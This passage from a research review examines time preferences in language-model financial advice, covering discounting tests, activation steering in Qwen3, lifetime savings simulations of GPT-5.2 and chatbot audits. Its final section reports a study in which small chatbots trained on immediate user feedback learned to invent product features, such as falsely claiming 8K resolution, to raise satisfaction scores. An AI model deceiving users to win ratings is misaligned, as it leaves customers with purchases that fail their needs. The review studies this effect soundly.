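where d is the delay and r is the extra payment as a share of the sooner one. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ show how much each of them matters. In ordinary discounting b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer delay has to come with a larger reward. For Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched on, the pattern was reversed, and the longer the delay, the less compensation it needed. Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, though short delays had little effect on it.

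The Kirby questionnaire assigns a discount rate, k, even to a respondent who values money more the longer it is delayed, and that k could easily be mistaken for a sign of patience. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different versions of Qwen3-4B, which comes with and without built-in reasoning, so comparing them doesn't prove that the Kirby score is wrong. But the comparison is a good reason to check that a model discounts at all before reporting how steeply.

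Reasoning seems to make models more consistent in general. *Sparks of Rationality* tested several basic rules of rational choice, including transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). Models from several companies broke these rules less often when they reasoned first. But general consistency doesn't guarantee sensible choices about time. Qwen3-4B's backwards treatment of delay appeared with its reasoning on, and Cook and colleagues found that the two reasoning versions of Phi 4 mostly did worse at the job search than the plain version.

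The same study tried to give models an emotion, either by describing it in the prompt or by altering the model's internal state. After a prompt describing even mild fear, the model never took a bet, whatever the odds. Altering the internal state produced smaller and more human-looking shifts, but less reliably. Sadness makes people less willing to wait for money, so emotion could plausibly affect a model's advice about delayed costs and benefits as well. However, the case that matters to users is asking for advice while they are afraid, which is different from telling the model that it is afraid.

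### A deadline that one option can't meet

For their deadline test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues wrote 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger payment in ten years, set at $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. With a five-year deadline, the larger payment is plainly the wrong choice because it arrives too late. Some prompts had no deadline.

With no deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the researchers studied most closely, made the same choice regardless of which option came first. With a deadline of one to five years, it chose the later sum 47–53% of the time, even though the money would arrive too late. Raising that sum from $100,000 to $500,000 or changing the option labels made almost no difference.

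The model mostly chose by position. Because the prompts presented the options in both orders equally often, these choices averaged out to about 50%, which could be mistaken for uncertainty. The result also shows how little one stability test can establish, since a researcher who swapped the options only in prompts without a deadline would have judged the model's preferences stable.

Of the 29 other models tested, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose, in 95–100% of cases, the payment that could arrive in time. The smaller Claude models appear to have used a crude either-or rule that failed at longer deadlines. A rule such as "take the early payment whenever there is a deadline" would always be right for a two-year deadline, but wrong for someone who needs the money in 15 years and could have had five times as much by waiting.

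People who consult a leading chatbot are therefore unlikely to encounter this error in its simplest form. The risk is greater in an app whose maker chose a small model to save money.

### Finding and changing the preference inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 forms its choice between sooner and later options. In one method, activation patching, they ran the model on two prompts that produced different choices, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer moved towards the first run's answer. If it did, that component helps cause the choice. They also trained probes, which are simple programs, to predict the model's leaning from its activations.

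Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, the upper half of the model. The component with the largest effect was in layer 24. Probes did best at layer 26, where they identified the lean correctly 99.2% of the time. Time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered groups in the activations, and these merged into a clear lean towards sooner or later at the point where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. So in this model, the lean is largely in place before the reply begins.

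The researchers could also change the model's preference by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activations while it runs. They derived the pattern from the difference between short-term and long-term text. Steering at layer 22 raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. If those were the only two possible answers, the chance of the long-term one would have risen from about 54% to 80%. In open-ended replies, steering moved the model from dealing with immediate problems to talking about strategy, and reversing the pattern did the opposite. Slightly stronger steering damaged the quality of the model's writing.

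Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers below the one where the preference was easiest to read. The best layer for monitoring an adviser's preference through its activations may therefore be a poor one for changing it. Layers 19 to 22 also carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far, so they are not dedicated to patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe their steering results, which come from one small model and one financial task, as suggestive.

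Cook and colleagues used the same technique to move Phi 4's δ across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but it had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. They made one pattern for patience and another for risk tolerance, and neither worked noticeably better.

Risk tolerance and patience may be hard to separate inside a model. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen found a direction in a model's activations that orders its choices between lotteries from cautious to risk-seeking. Pushing the model towards risk made it more patient, lowering its discount rate, and pushing it towards caution had the opposite effect. They report that the link is reversed in people, among whom the cautious tend to be patient. The same push only weakly affected how selfishly the model shared money, so it didn't simply disturb every preference.

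If caution and impatience rise together, a developer who makes an adviser more careful with customers' money may also make it give less weight to retirement. The link makes some sense, since a payment due in ten years is less certain than one due today. But a user who dislikes risky shares hasn't asked for a shorter time horizon, so a developer who changes one trait should test the other.

### Instructions to be rational

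Adding an instruction to the prompt is an easier remedy, and it can be used on models whose internals outsiders can't access. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tried this on 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Of its 16 questions from psychology, six were about preferences, and one of those tested for present bias.

Among the leading models, GPT-4 gave time-consistent answers in all 100 trials. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed their preferences in all 100, as most people do, and Llama 3 70B did so in 93. Each model's answers barely varied across trials, so chance doesn't explain the reversals.

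The models may have learned the reversal from textbooks, because the question is modelled on a well-known example. On a hyperbolic curve, taking $100 today over $110 tomorrow requires a discount rate (k) above 0.1, about eight times the figure for ordinary adults on the Kirby questionnaire. The models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested were far more patient than those adults. Those were different models, but a gap this large suggests that Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro had learned the expected answer.

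The researchers then began the prompt with a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor. This raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3 percentage points, averaged over the 12 models. Asking it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points. Both effects are small. Five of the six questions were about risk or uncertainty, so the effect on present bias could be larger or smaller.

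On three questions about risk, a more detailed prompt with a four-step procedure for making rational decisions brought no improvement. Another, which summarized common human errors and said to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29 points. The summary may have made the models more likely to give the answers people usually give. Adding a paragraph on the dangers of present bias to an adviser's instructions could therefore make the bias worse, so developers who do this should test the result.

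### Does an unstable bias cancel out?

A model that leans towards the present in one wording and the future in another can give every user bad advice even if its errors cancel on average. Suppose many people who earn $50,000 ask the same model how much to save, and the right answer for all of them is 10%. Depending on some detail of the prompt, half get an answer of 5% and half get 15%, so the average is correct. After 40 years at a 5% return above inflation, the first group would have about $302,000 each and the second about $906,000, while saving 10% would have produced about $604,000.

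The second group's extra money does nothing for the first, and both groups have lost something. To see how much, suppose that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and that she has no other pension. If s is the share of income she saves and 10% is right for her, we can write her lifetime satisfaction as

U = 0.9 ln(1 − s) + 0.1 ln s

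which is highest at s = 0.1. Saving 5% is then as bad for her as losing about 2% of her spending in every year of her life. Saving 15% is as bad as losing about 1.1%. These losses are much smaller than the final balances suggest, because the woman with $302,000 had an extra $2,500 to spend in each working year. A state pension would reduce hers further. But they are still losses, and averaging them gives about 1.6%, where averaging the advice gave an error of zero.

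Some variation in advice is desirable, because people differ. If 5% were right for half of these users and 15% for the other half, a good adviser would give each group its own answer. An adviser whose answer depended on the order of the options would be wrong for about half of each group. The role-playing tests are discouraging, because descriptions of different people barely affected the models' choices about waiting, while irrelevant changes of wording had large effects. These tests are only indirect evidence, though, because the models were playing those people rather than advising them.

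The argument holds for total saving across the country, and largely for a saver who asks again every year. But an audit that reported only the average recommendation in this example would find no bias, because the differences cancel out. It also needs to report the spread and show which features of the prompt produce it. The 5% and 15% figures are invented, so we would need to audit real savings advice to learn how wide the spread is in practice.

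The argument's greatest weakness is the assumption that instability is random. Most of the shifts described here had an identifiable cause, such as the order of the options, the subject of the problem or an instruction in the prompt, and many users can share the same cause. If a budgeting app always lists "spend it now" before "save it", a model that chooses by position will push all the app's users the same way, even though its errors would cancel out if the app used both orders equally. In a recession, millions of people may mention the crisis in their prompts, and a model that reacted as DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini did to a disaster would favour the present for all of them. Language can have the same effect, as the gap between GPT-4's answers in Malay and Russian suggests.

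A user can catch some of these errors by asking again in a new conversation, with the options in the opposite order. If the recommendation changes, it depended on something irrelevant. A recommendation that stays the same may still be wrong, because this test can't detect a consistent bias.

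## Audits and lifetime simulations of the advice itself

To find a consistent bias in a chatbot's advice, a researcher has to collect many recommendations, turn them into amounts of money and work out their consequences. Choukhmane and colleagues did this for whole lifetimes of advice from GPT-5.2. They found a consistent bias in the savings advice, which favoured the future over the present for most of life.

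### From a prompt to a year's budget

Of the 1,000 people who took the survey, 952 gave usable answers. They wrote about 97 words each, and fewer than half mentioned a dollar amount. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. The odds that they lose a job, change jobs or get a raise come from American data. Safe savings earn 2% a year above inflation, and a diversified share fund earns 8.4% on average, with large swings.

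For each simulated year, the researchers pick a random prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status and replace the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, then applies fixed rules to convert the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for four types of investment. Finally, the simulation draws that year's job changes, pay and market returns, and the new figures feed into the next year's prompt.

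The paper works through one year for a 26-year-old who takes home $62,223 and has $17,938 in safe savings and $6,442 in shares. The prompt came from a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings and said they struggled "to justify spending". GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing 15–25% of pay, and moving $300–600 a month into an account labelled "FUN". GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 of new shares and $5,400 of new safe savings, which is a saving rate of 29%.

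The $12,445 is 20% of take-home pay, the midpoint of the suggested range. The source of the $5,400 is less clear. It is within $5 of the amount needed to raise the safe savings to four and a half months' pay, the midpoint for the emergency fund, but it is also exactly 12 payments of $450, the midpoint for the FUN account. If GPT-5 Mini calculated it from the FUN payments, it counted money for nights out as savings, and the saving rate it recommended was really 20%.

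Mistakes of that kind could make the advice look more patient than it was. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 all the person's figures and had it return dollar amounts directly. The lifetime patterns of spending and investment hardly changed, so translation errors probably don't explain the main results, though they may distort individual cases.

### More savings than people have now

More than 20% of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Almost all the simulated people, who followed the advice every year, had more than that by age 30, and they typically had over $1 million by 65. A third of respondents owned no shares, whereas over 99% of the simulated people owned some, according to the March 2026 version of the study by Choukhmane and colleagues. Shares, mostly held in diversified funds, made up about 65% of the simulated people's savings on average,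 and the proportion fell after about age 45, as standard theory recommends.

A single year of advice has a much smaller effect. When the researchers applied GPT-5.2's recommendations to the respondents' actual finances, the proportion who owned shares rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The large gains depend on starting at 22 with no debt and following the advice for decades.

These results count against the fear that chatbots tell people to enjoy themselves now and worry later. Nobody designed GPT-5.2 specifically to improve household finances, and the researchers note that a system built to keep users engaged might have told them what they wanted to hear. GPT-5.2 did tell the 26-year-old that going out more was fine, but it included a plan for automatic investing in the same reply.

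The simulation assigned prompts at random within each group, so the researchers could compare the advice that similar simulated people got from prompts on different topics. Prompts that mentioned inflation, recession or similar concerns led to a saving rate about 4 percentage points higher. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini had moved the other way, towards the sooner payment, when told that they were living through a disaster. A recession is milder than a disaster and the models differ, but in a downturn, when many users share the same worry, GPT-5.2 would probably err by recommending too much saving. Prompts that mentioned financial hardship lowered the saving rate by about 10 points, which makes sense for people who need the money now.

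### A discount factor above 1

To summarise how patient the advice was, the researchers solved their life-cycle model for more than 24,000 combinations of a yearly discount factor and a level of risk aversion. They chose the combination whose simulated people most closely matched those following the advice, judged by wealth relative to income before 65 and by the proportion held in shares. The paper calls the discount factor β, but it corresponds to δ in the formulas for exponential discounting and is unrelated to present bias.

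| Model and prompts | Yearly discount factor | Weight on enjoyment 40 years away |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, respondents' prompts | 1.034 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, respondents' prompts | 1.032 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, respondents' prompts | 1.054 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.2, researchers' own prompt | 0.990 | 0.67 |

A weight of 3.8 means that an hour of pleasure at 66 is worth nearly four times the same hour at 26. Hardly anyone would endorse that on reflection, so if we take the number literally, the advice is too patient, which is the opposite error from short-termism. Three models from two companies share the pattern, which supports the premise that millions of users could receive the same error.

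However, the average saving rates of employed people suggest a simpler explanation, so it would be a mistake to picture GPT-5.2 as weighing old age against youth and favouring old age. A negative rate in the table means that people spend more than they earn.

| Age | Saving rate on GPT-5.2's advice | Saving rate in the life-cycle model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 22–29 | 21% | 40% |
| 30–39 | 19% | 23% |
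| 40–49 | 18% | −4% |
| 50–59 | 14% | −48% |

The advice barely changes for 30 years, as it would under a rule such as "save 20%". Nearly a third of the recommended saving rates were exact multiples of 10%. People in the life-cycle model save a lot at first and then start spending their savings, while people who follow GPT-5.2's advice keep adding to savings that are already large. The fitting procedure can adjust only two parameters to match this behaviour, and a discount factor above 1 gives the closest fit.

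The discount factor therefore hides a difference between ages. In their twenties, simulated people following GPT-5.2's advice spent about $34,600 a year, compared with $25,500 in the life-cycle model. In their fifties they spent $54,900, compared with $85,800. By the model's standard, they saved too little in their twenties and far too much in their fifties. Few real people in their twenties could save 40% of their pay, so the model is a doubtful guide to what they should do. But the comparison shows that an adviser with no time preference can look short-sighted at one age and excessively patient at another.

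Choukhmane and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The advice might allow for leaving an inheritance, although respondents rarely mentioned one. Or it might be set high because people tend to fall short of their targets. Someone who saves only two-thirds of a recommended 15% still saves 10%. A human adviser might do this deliberately, but these results can't show whether the advice reflects such a strategy or just repeats a popular rule.

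### Savings that stay unspent

The clearest errors concern when to use savings. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and so did the spending GPT-5.2 recommended. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls, because people live on their savings until they find work. Unemployed people in their thirties who followed the advice had about $164,000 on average, though a few large fortunes may raise that figure. They still spent only $19,300 of their $22,000 in yearly benefits. Those in their twenties saved 17% of their benefits.

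GPT-5.2 often had no information about these people's savings, because a prompt mentioned savings only if the original respondent had. But when the researchers added every balance to the prompt, its recommended response to job loss was nearly identical. Real households also cut their spending sharply when someone loses a job, so the model may have recommended what people usually do. After years of advising these people to build an emergency fund, it failed to advise them to use it when they lost a job.

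The same thing happened in retirement. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, which matches a popular rule for making a pension pot last. GPT-5 Mini applied the percentage to each year's remaining balance. A retiree with $1 million, half of it in shares, would earn about 4.1% after tax in an average year of the simulation. If she earned that every year, withdrawing 4% would leave her with roughly $1 million when she died at 90. She could have spent about $65,000 a year, rather than $40,000, and used up the money over 25 years.

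This is excess patience, because she goes without things she could afford at 70 to protect money she will never spend. Even the fitted life-cycle model, with a discount factor of 1.034, almost never produced withdrawals below 4%. The researchers did not use withdrawals to fit the model, so the withdrawals are separate evidence of the same tendency.

A cautious retiree has reasons to withdraw less than my example allows, since returns vary and she doesn't know when she will die. The simulation includes both risks but leaves out the cost of nursing-home care. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that many human advisers recommend withdrawing even less than 4% because of longer lives and the cost of care. Adding care costs to the model would therefore shrink the error, and might remove it for some retirees.

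### A prompt from finance professors

The researchers also wrote their own prompt, which they call the academic prompt. In it, they asked GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning. They listed the client's age, job status, current and past income, and every balance, and stated what to assume about taxes, state pensions and investment returns. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 relied less on round numbers and recommended more spending in retirement and smaller spending cuts after a job loss. The implied discount factor fell to 0.990, which is within the normal range for a patient person.

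Better information and a reminder to plan ahead may explain the improvement. But the academic prompt also said that the client was single, had no dependents and did "not care about wealth after death". Any adviser given those details should recommend spending more in old age. Some of the apparent improvement in planning could therefore come from following a stated preference that the ordinary prompts lacked. The researchers could test this by adding only that sentence to the respondents' prompts.

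The one remaining fault was that GPT-5.2 rarely told people to rebalance, which means selling some of what has risen and buying what has fallen to restore the intended mix of investments. Without rebalancing, a portfolio can become much riskier over decades than its owner chose.

"Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told MIT Sloan. A company could put most of the academic prompt into an app's hidden instructions, where it would help every user. The chatbot would still have to ask each user about her balances and her wishes about an inheritance.

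### Whose prompts lead to more wealth

When the researchers ran the simulation with prompts from one group of respondents at a time, wealth at age 60 differed by 4–6%. Pay, job losses and market returns were the same in every run, so only the prompts and replies could have caused the gaps.

Prompts from people who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice led to about $100,000 less at age 60 than prompts from those who had. Nearly all of this gap came from lower saving. GPT-5.2 received only the prompt, so the difference must come from what people wrote. One experienced user told it to answer as a chartered financial analyst with over 20 years' experience. A user without recent experience asked for a budget on $20 an hour that would leave $200 a month for savings, and an adviser that follows that request will recommend saving $200 a month.

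The other gaps in wealth at 60 come mainly from differences in investment risk. Women's prompts led to $60,000 less than men's, and prompts from people who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions led to $46,000 less than prompts from those who got all five right. The chatbot advised both women and the less literate group to hold less in shares. Total saving was almost the same for women and men, and slightly higher for the less literate group than for the more literate one. More cautious investment advice can therefore look like short-termism if wealth at 60 is the only measure.

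To find out how much of the gender gap came from the model, the researchers took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The model recommended a share of diversified equities 1.5 percentage points lower for women's prompts labelled as women's than for men's prompts labelled as men's. Differences in what users asked accounted for 0.96 points of this gap, or about two-thirds. The other 0.54 points came from the label, meaning that the model treated identical requests differently. Labels for race had no clear effect, although subtler signals, such as names or dialect, might have one.

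### The same prompt, five times

To measure how much savings advice varies by chance, the researchers sent each respondent's prompt through the whole process five times. For the typical respondent, recommended spending for the year had a standard deviation of $3,220. Repeating only the translation produced a standard deviation of $335, so most of the variation came from GPT-5.2. For comparison, if half of a group of people earning $50,000 were advised to save 5% and half to save 15%, the standard deviation would be $2,500, which is less than the $3,220 found here.

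If a saver asks once and sets up an automatic payment, an error of $3,220 a year changes her balance after 40 years by about $389,000 at a 5% return. If she asks again every year and the errors are independent, the typical effect is about $70,000. Either figure could matter more to her than the average gap between men's and women's prompts. The simulated people ask every year, so the simulations understate the risk of relying on a single answer.

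### What the simulation can't detect

The simulated users send one message, receive at most 200 words and start a new conversation the next year with no record of the last. A real user might reply that 20% is impossible, or mention a child who starts college in three years, and get a different plan. A chatbot with memory might detect that a 55-year-old has already saved enough, but it might also repeat its first recommendation to stay consistent, so it's unclear whether memory would reduce the error.

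The simulated people also follow the advice exactly, which real people seldom do. If most users save less than GPT-5.2 recommends, advice that would be too patient if followed exactly could still work out well. The researchers describe their results as the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it.

Another gap is that the simulated people can't borrow, so none of them can run up a credit card balance while paying into a pension, a textbook case of present bias. The translation rules also count debt payments as spending, so advice to clear a credit card before investing would look like advice to save less.

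The researchers could also have missed present bias because they fitted a single, constant discount factor. That method can't detect a chatbot that recommends the right saving rate but tells people to start next year. Testing for this would require questions about timing, such as whether to raise a pension contribution today or in January.

The life-cycle model also can't show how patient each of the 952 respondents should be. According to the March version, the survey asked respondents about their time preferences, so the researchers could compare each person's stated patience with the advice her own prompt produced. That would test for short-termism and excess patience more directly than any average.

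### Seven chatbots and one household

Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) took a simpler approach and compared chatbots' answers to the same questions. In August 2025 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity how much a 30-year-old should keep for emergencies, how much a 67-year-old should withdraw each year, and how a cautious 30-year-old should invest $300,000. They then repeated the questions, changing only the person's race or gender.

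Quartz (2026) reported that chatbots recommended emergency funds ranging from $19,500 to $37,500 for a household with an income of $100,000, two children and no mortgage. Claude's figure of $37,500 equals four and a half months of gross pay, the midpoint of the usual three to six months. The same rule gives $19,500 if the household spends $52,000 a year. The difference may therefore come from whether the chatbots multiplied income or expenses, rather than from how they weighed sacrifice now against security later.

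Accounts of the withdrawal results conflict. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, a release from the University of Georgia, where two of the researchers work, states that all seven chatbots recommended 4% for everyone. Quartz reports that two recommended 5% for some people, and the Star-Telegram also says two recommended 5%. If a retiree raises her withdrawals with inflation and her savings earn a steady 2% above it, withdrawing 5% of the starting balance uses up the money at about age 93, while 4% lasts until 102. But all three accounts agree that 4% was the usual answer, which suggests that chatbots commonly default to the 4% rule, as GPT-5.2 does.

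Some answers changed with race or gender. DeepSeek put 75% of the African American man's portfolio in bonds, compared with 30% for the white man and the white woman. Since the investor had a low tolerance for risk, 75% may have been the better advice. The 45-point gap is much larger than the 6.5 points by which GPT-5.2's recommended equity share typically varied when Choukhmane and colleagues repeated a prompt, but DeepSeek's answers may vary more than GPT-5.2's. An auditor would have to repeat each question many times to rule out chance.

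This audit is better evidence that chatbots disagree than that they have a bias about time, because none of its three questions varied how long the person had to wait. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented investors, who differed in time horizon, risk tolerance and other features. Varying many features at once lets researchers estimate how much each one affects the recommendation, so they could detect a model that ignored the time horizon even if its individual answers looked sensible. Like the suitability rules, however, the test covers when people need their money but not how much they value the future.

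### How well a model's choices predict its advice

GPT-5.2 recommended so much saving that people died rich. The early choice experiments would have suggested very different advice. In Goli and Singh's dollar questions, GPT-4 chose to wait only when the return reached 119% a year. No pension pays that, so an adviser with the same preference would tell everyone to spend their money now.

Those models are two and a half years of development apart, and the two numbers also measure different things. The choice experiments estimate a discount rate on money, while the life-cycle model estimates a discount factor on wellbeing. Putting them on one scale requires assumptions about returns and about how quickly the benefit of extra spending shrinks as spending rises.

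The contrast is sharpest for unemployed people. When Cook and colleagues had small models play a jobseeker, many accepted poor offers as though next month barely mattered. GPT-5.2, by contrast, advised unemployed people to live on their benefits and leave their savings alone. A failure to solve a planning problem is a more likely cause of both results than the extreme impatience the first suggests or the extreme patience the second suggests.

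Advice also gives a model more room to repeat standard guidance. GPT-5.2 brought up emergency funds and similar topics in 84% of its replies, although only 6% of respondents had raised them. It mentioned high-yield savings accounts in 59% of replies, compared with 3.5% of prompts. A choice between $100 now and $150 in a year leaves little room for such guidance, so a model could choose impatiently on these questions and still recommend an emergency fund to everyone who asks for advice.

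None of these studies tested the same model on both choices between dated payments and a lifetime of requests for advice. Building on the steering experiments, a researcher could strengthen the long-term signal in Qwen3-32B, confirm that the model had become more willing to wait for money, and then give it the respondents' prompts. If its recommended saving rates also rose, that would show a causal link between the model's own choices and its advice. If they stayed at 20%, developers could focus more on the rules of thumb than on questionnaire scores. Until someone runs such a test, a low discount rate on a questionnaire is weak evidence of how a chatbot will advise a saver.

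### Climate and health answers

The evidence about climate advice is much thinner. Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, and his co-authors examined what four chatbots recommended for nine environmental problems. Environmental Health News' *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports that the chatbots consistently proposed incremental measures over radical ones. They also emphasised the role of governments and played down that of businesses and investors. Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* reports that newer versions were just as biased as older ones. Van der Ven was surprised by how often the chatbots recommended public awareness campaigns, which he says don't work.

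The study measured the scale of the proposed changes, which is separate from how long their effects take to arrive. A modest carbon tax that rises for 50 years is an incremental measure with a long horizon, while an immediate ban on new cars is a radical measure that might aim at quick results. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations could also prefer small steps because parliaments are more likely to pass them. The finding is consistent with short-termism, since small measures cost less now and may leave more damage for later. But other causes explain it at least as well, including a reluctance to take sides in politics.

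An audit of a chatbot's time preferences would need to measure its discount rate. A researcher could ask whether preventing $1 million of damage in a century is worth a given cost today, and vary that cost until the chatbot's answer changed. The cost at that point would imply the rate. The researcher would also need to repeat the test with ordinary questions about climate policy, because a chatbot that recognises a discounting problem may apply a textbook formula that it never uses elsewhere.

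Commercial pressure could add a bias that current audits wouldn't find. In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven imagines an oil company sponsoring a chatbot's answer about climate change. This example is a prediction about advertising and gives no evidence about the chatbots he studied.

None of these audits covers health, and their results don't transfer easily. If health advice resembles financial advice, a chatbot will repeat the standard recommendations to exercise, eat well and stop smoking, which all favour the future. Paternalism would then be the likelier error, but this is a guess. A test of medical accuracy wouldn't show whether it is right, because a chatbot can describe the risks of smoking correctly and still give the smoker's priorities too much or too little weight.

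A researcher could test a chatbot with prompts from two smokers that are identical except for one sentence. In that sentence, the first woman says that she wants to quit but keeps putting it off, and the second says that she knows the risks and would rather go on smoking. A chatbot that gives both the same plan to quit is ignoring what the second woman wants, and one that tells both there's no hurry is failing the first. The researcher could then change the delay before the harm appears from five years to 30 and see whether the advice to each woman changes.

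## Training experiments: what short and long reward horizons teach an adviser

Audits show what a finished model recommends but reveal little about how it came to do so. To study that, researchers train small models on different kinds of feedback and compare the results. The experiments differ mainly in their reward horizon, which is how long after an answer its effects still count toward its score. A rating that someone gives at the end of a chat has a horizon of seconds, while a score based on how a purchase or a pension turned out has a much longer one.

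A reward horizon is different from a discount rate. A model trained only on raters' immediate reactions will still learn to recommend saving a lot if those raters admire thrift. A short horizon is a problem because it rewards advice that sounds good before its results are known, and mistakes about the distant future already take a long time to discover.

### Where delay enters the ratings

Developers commonly shape a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

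1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model.

Delay causes problems in the first step. The value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it, so a rater who judges it at the end of the conversation has to predict the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that this prediction depends partly on what the chatbot has just told the rater.

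Suppose a rater who earns $50,000 a year compares two answers about retirement. One recommends saving 15% of her pay and forecasts $906,000 after 40 years, assuming a 5% return above inflation. The other recommends saving 10% and forecasts about $998,000, assuming 7%. She will probably prefer the second because it lets her save less and forecasts a larger sum. If the return turns out to be 5%, following that advice will leave her with $604,000, but she can't learn that from the conversation.

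Theories of RLHF often assume that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

where V_A and V_B are the values she expects from each. If A is honest and truly worth 2 units more than B, a well-informed rater picks it 88% of the time. But if B's rosy forecast makes her expect B to be worth 1 unit more, she picks A only 27% of the time. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because the same forecast misleads all of them, and the third step then teaches the chatbot to make more such forecasts.

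Liang and colleagues call the result positive illusion, in which a chatbot invents or exaggerates good points and plays down bad ones. In savings advice, this could lead people to save too little or too much. An inflated forecast makes small contributions look sufficient, which favours spending now, but it also makes every dollar saved look more rewarding, which favours saving more.

### Chatbots that recommend televisions, restaurants and courses

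Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that helped customers choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each customer had a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price. They chose from three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the list, but the customer had to ask about the features. The list left some features unspecified, so the chatbot could guess.

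The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. It compared conversations with two competing shops and chose the service it preferred. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train the chatbot in each of the three settings. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer chose right after the conversations. Under hindsight feedback, it was first shown whether the item it had bought met the requirement.

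The researchers scored each outcome for true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase failed the requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C both had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while B cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. Buying C would score 1, and buying A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The version trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

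As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task under two common training methods, PPO and DPO. Both measures are on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO keeps generating new answers and scoring them with a reward model, while DPO learns directly from the recorded comparisons.

| Method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
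|---|---:|---:|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that failed their requirement. Their average satisfaction of 0.97 corresponds to 4.9 on the five-point scale they used, so nearly all of them were delighted with the service. Hindsight feedback raised both utility and satisfaction during training, but satisfaction finished at only 3.8 out of 5. A company that compared the two chatbots by satisfaction alone would therefore release the one that misled most of its customers.

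Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with restaurants and courses. Training on shopping conversations also affected its honesty on other tasks. On tests for made-up information, its average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback. Its score for shifting answers to suit the user's opinions changed very little with either kind of feedback.

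### What shoppers said before and after

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to play the customer. Each person went through one shopping scenario with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on one of the two kinds of feedback. They asked it questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service a second time, and buyers could return the item.

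| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (from returns) | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these first ratings were also not significantly linked to how good people's purchases were. A developer who collected only these ratings would have learned almost nothing about whether the advice worked.

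Real people were misled too, which partly answers the objection that the raters were simulated. But simulated customers still supplied all the training feedback. To check them, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A simulator that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

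The participants also had nothing of their own at stake. The researchers told each of them what to look for, which made true utility easy to score. A 29-year-old with $400 to spare is given no such criteria, and she may not know what she wants from retirement.

### Why a pension is harder than a television

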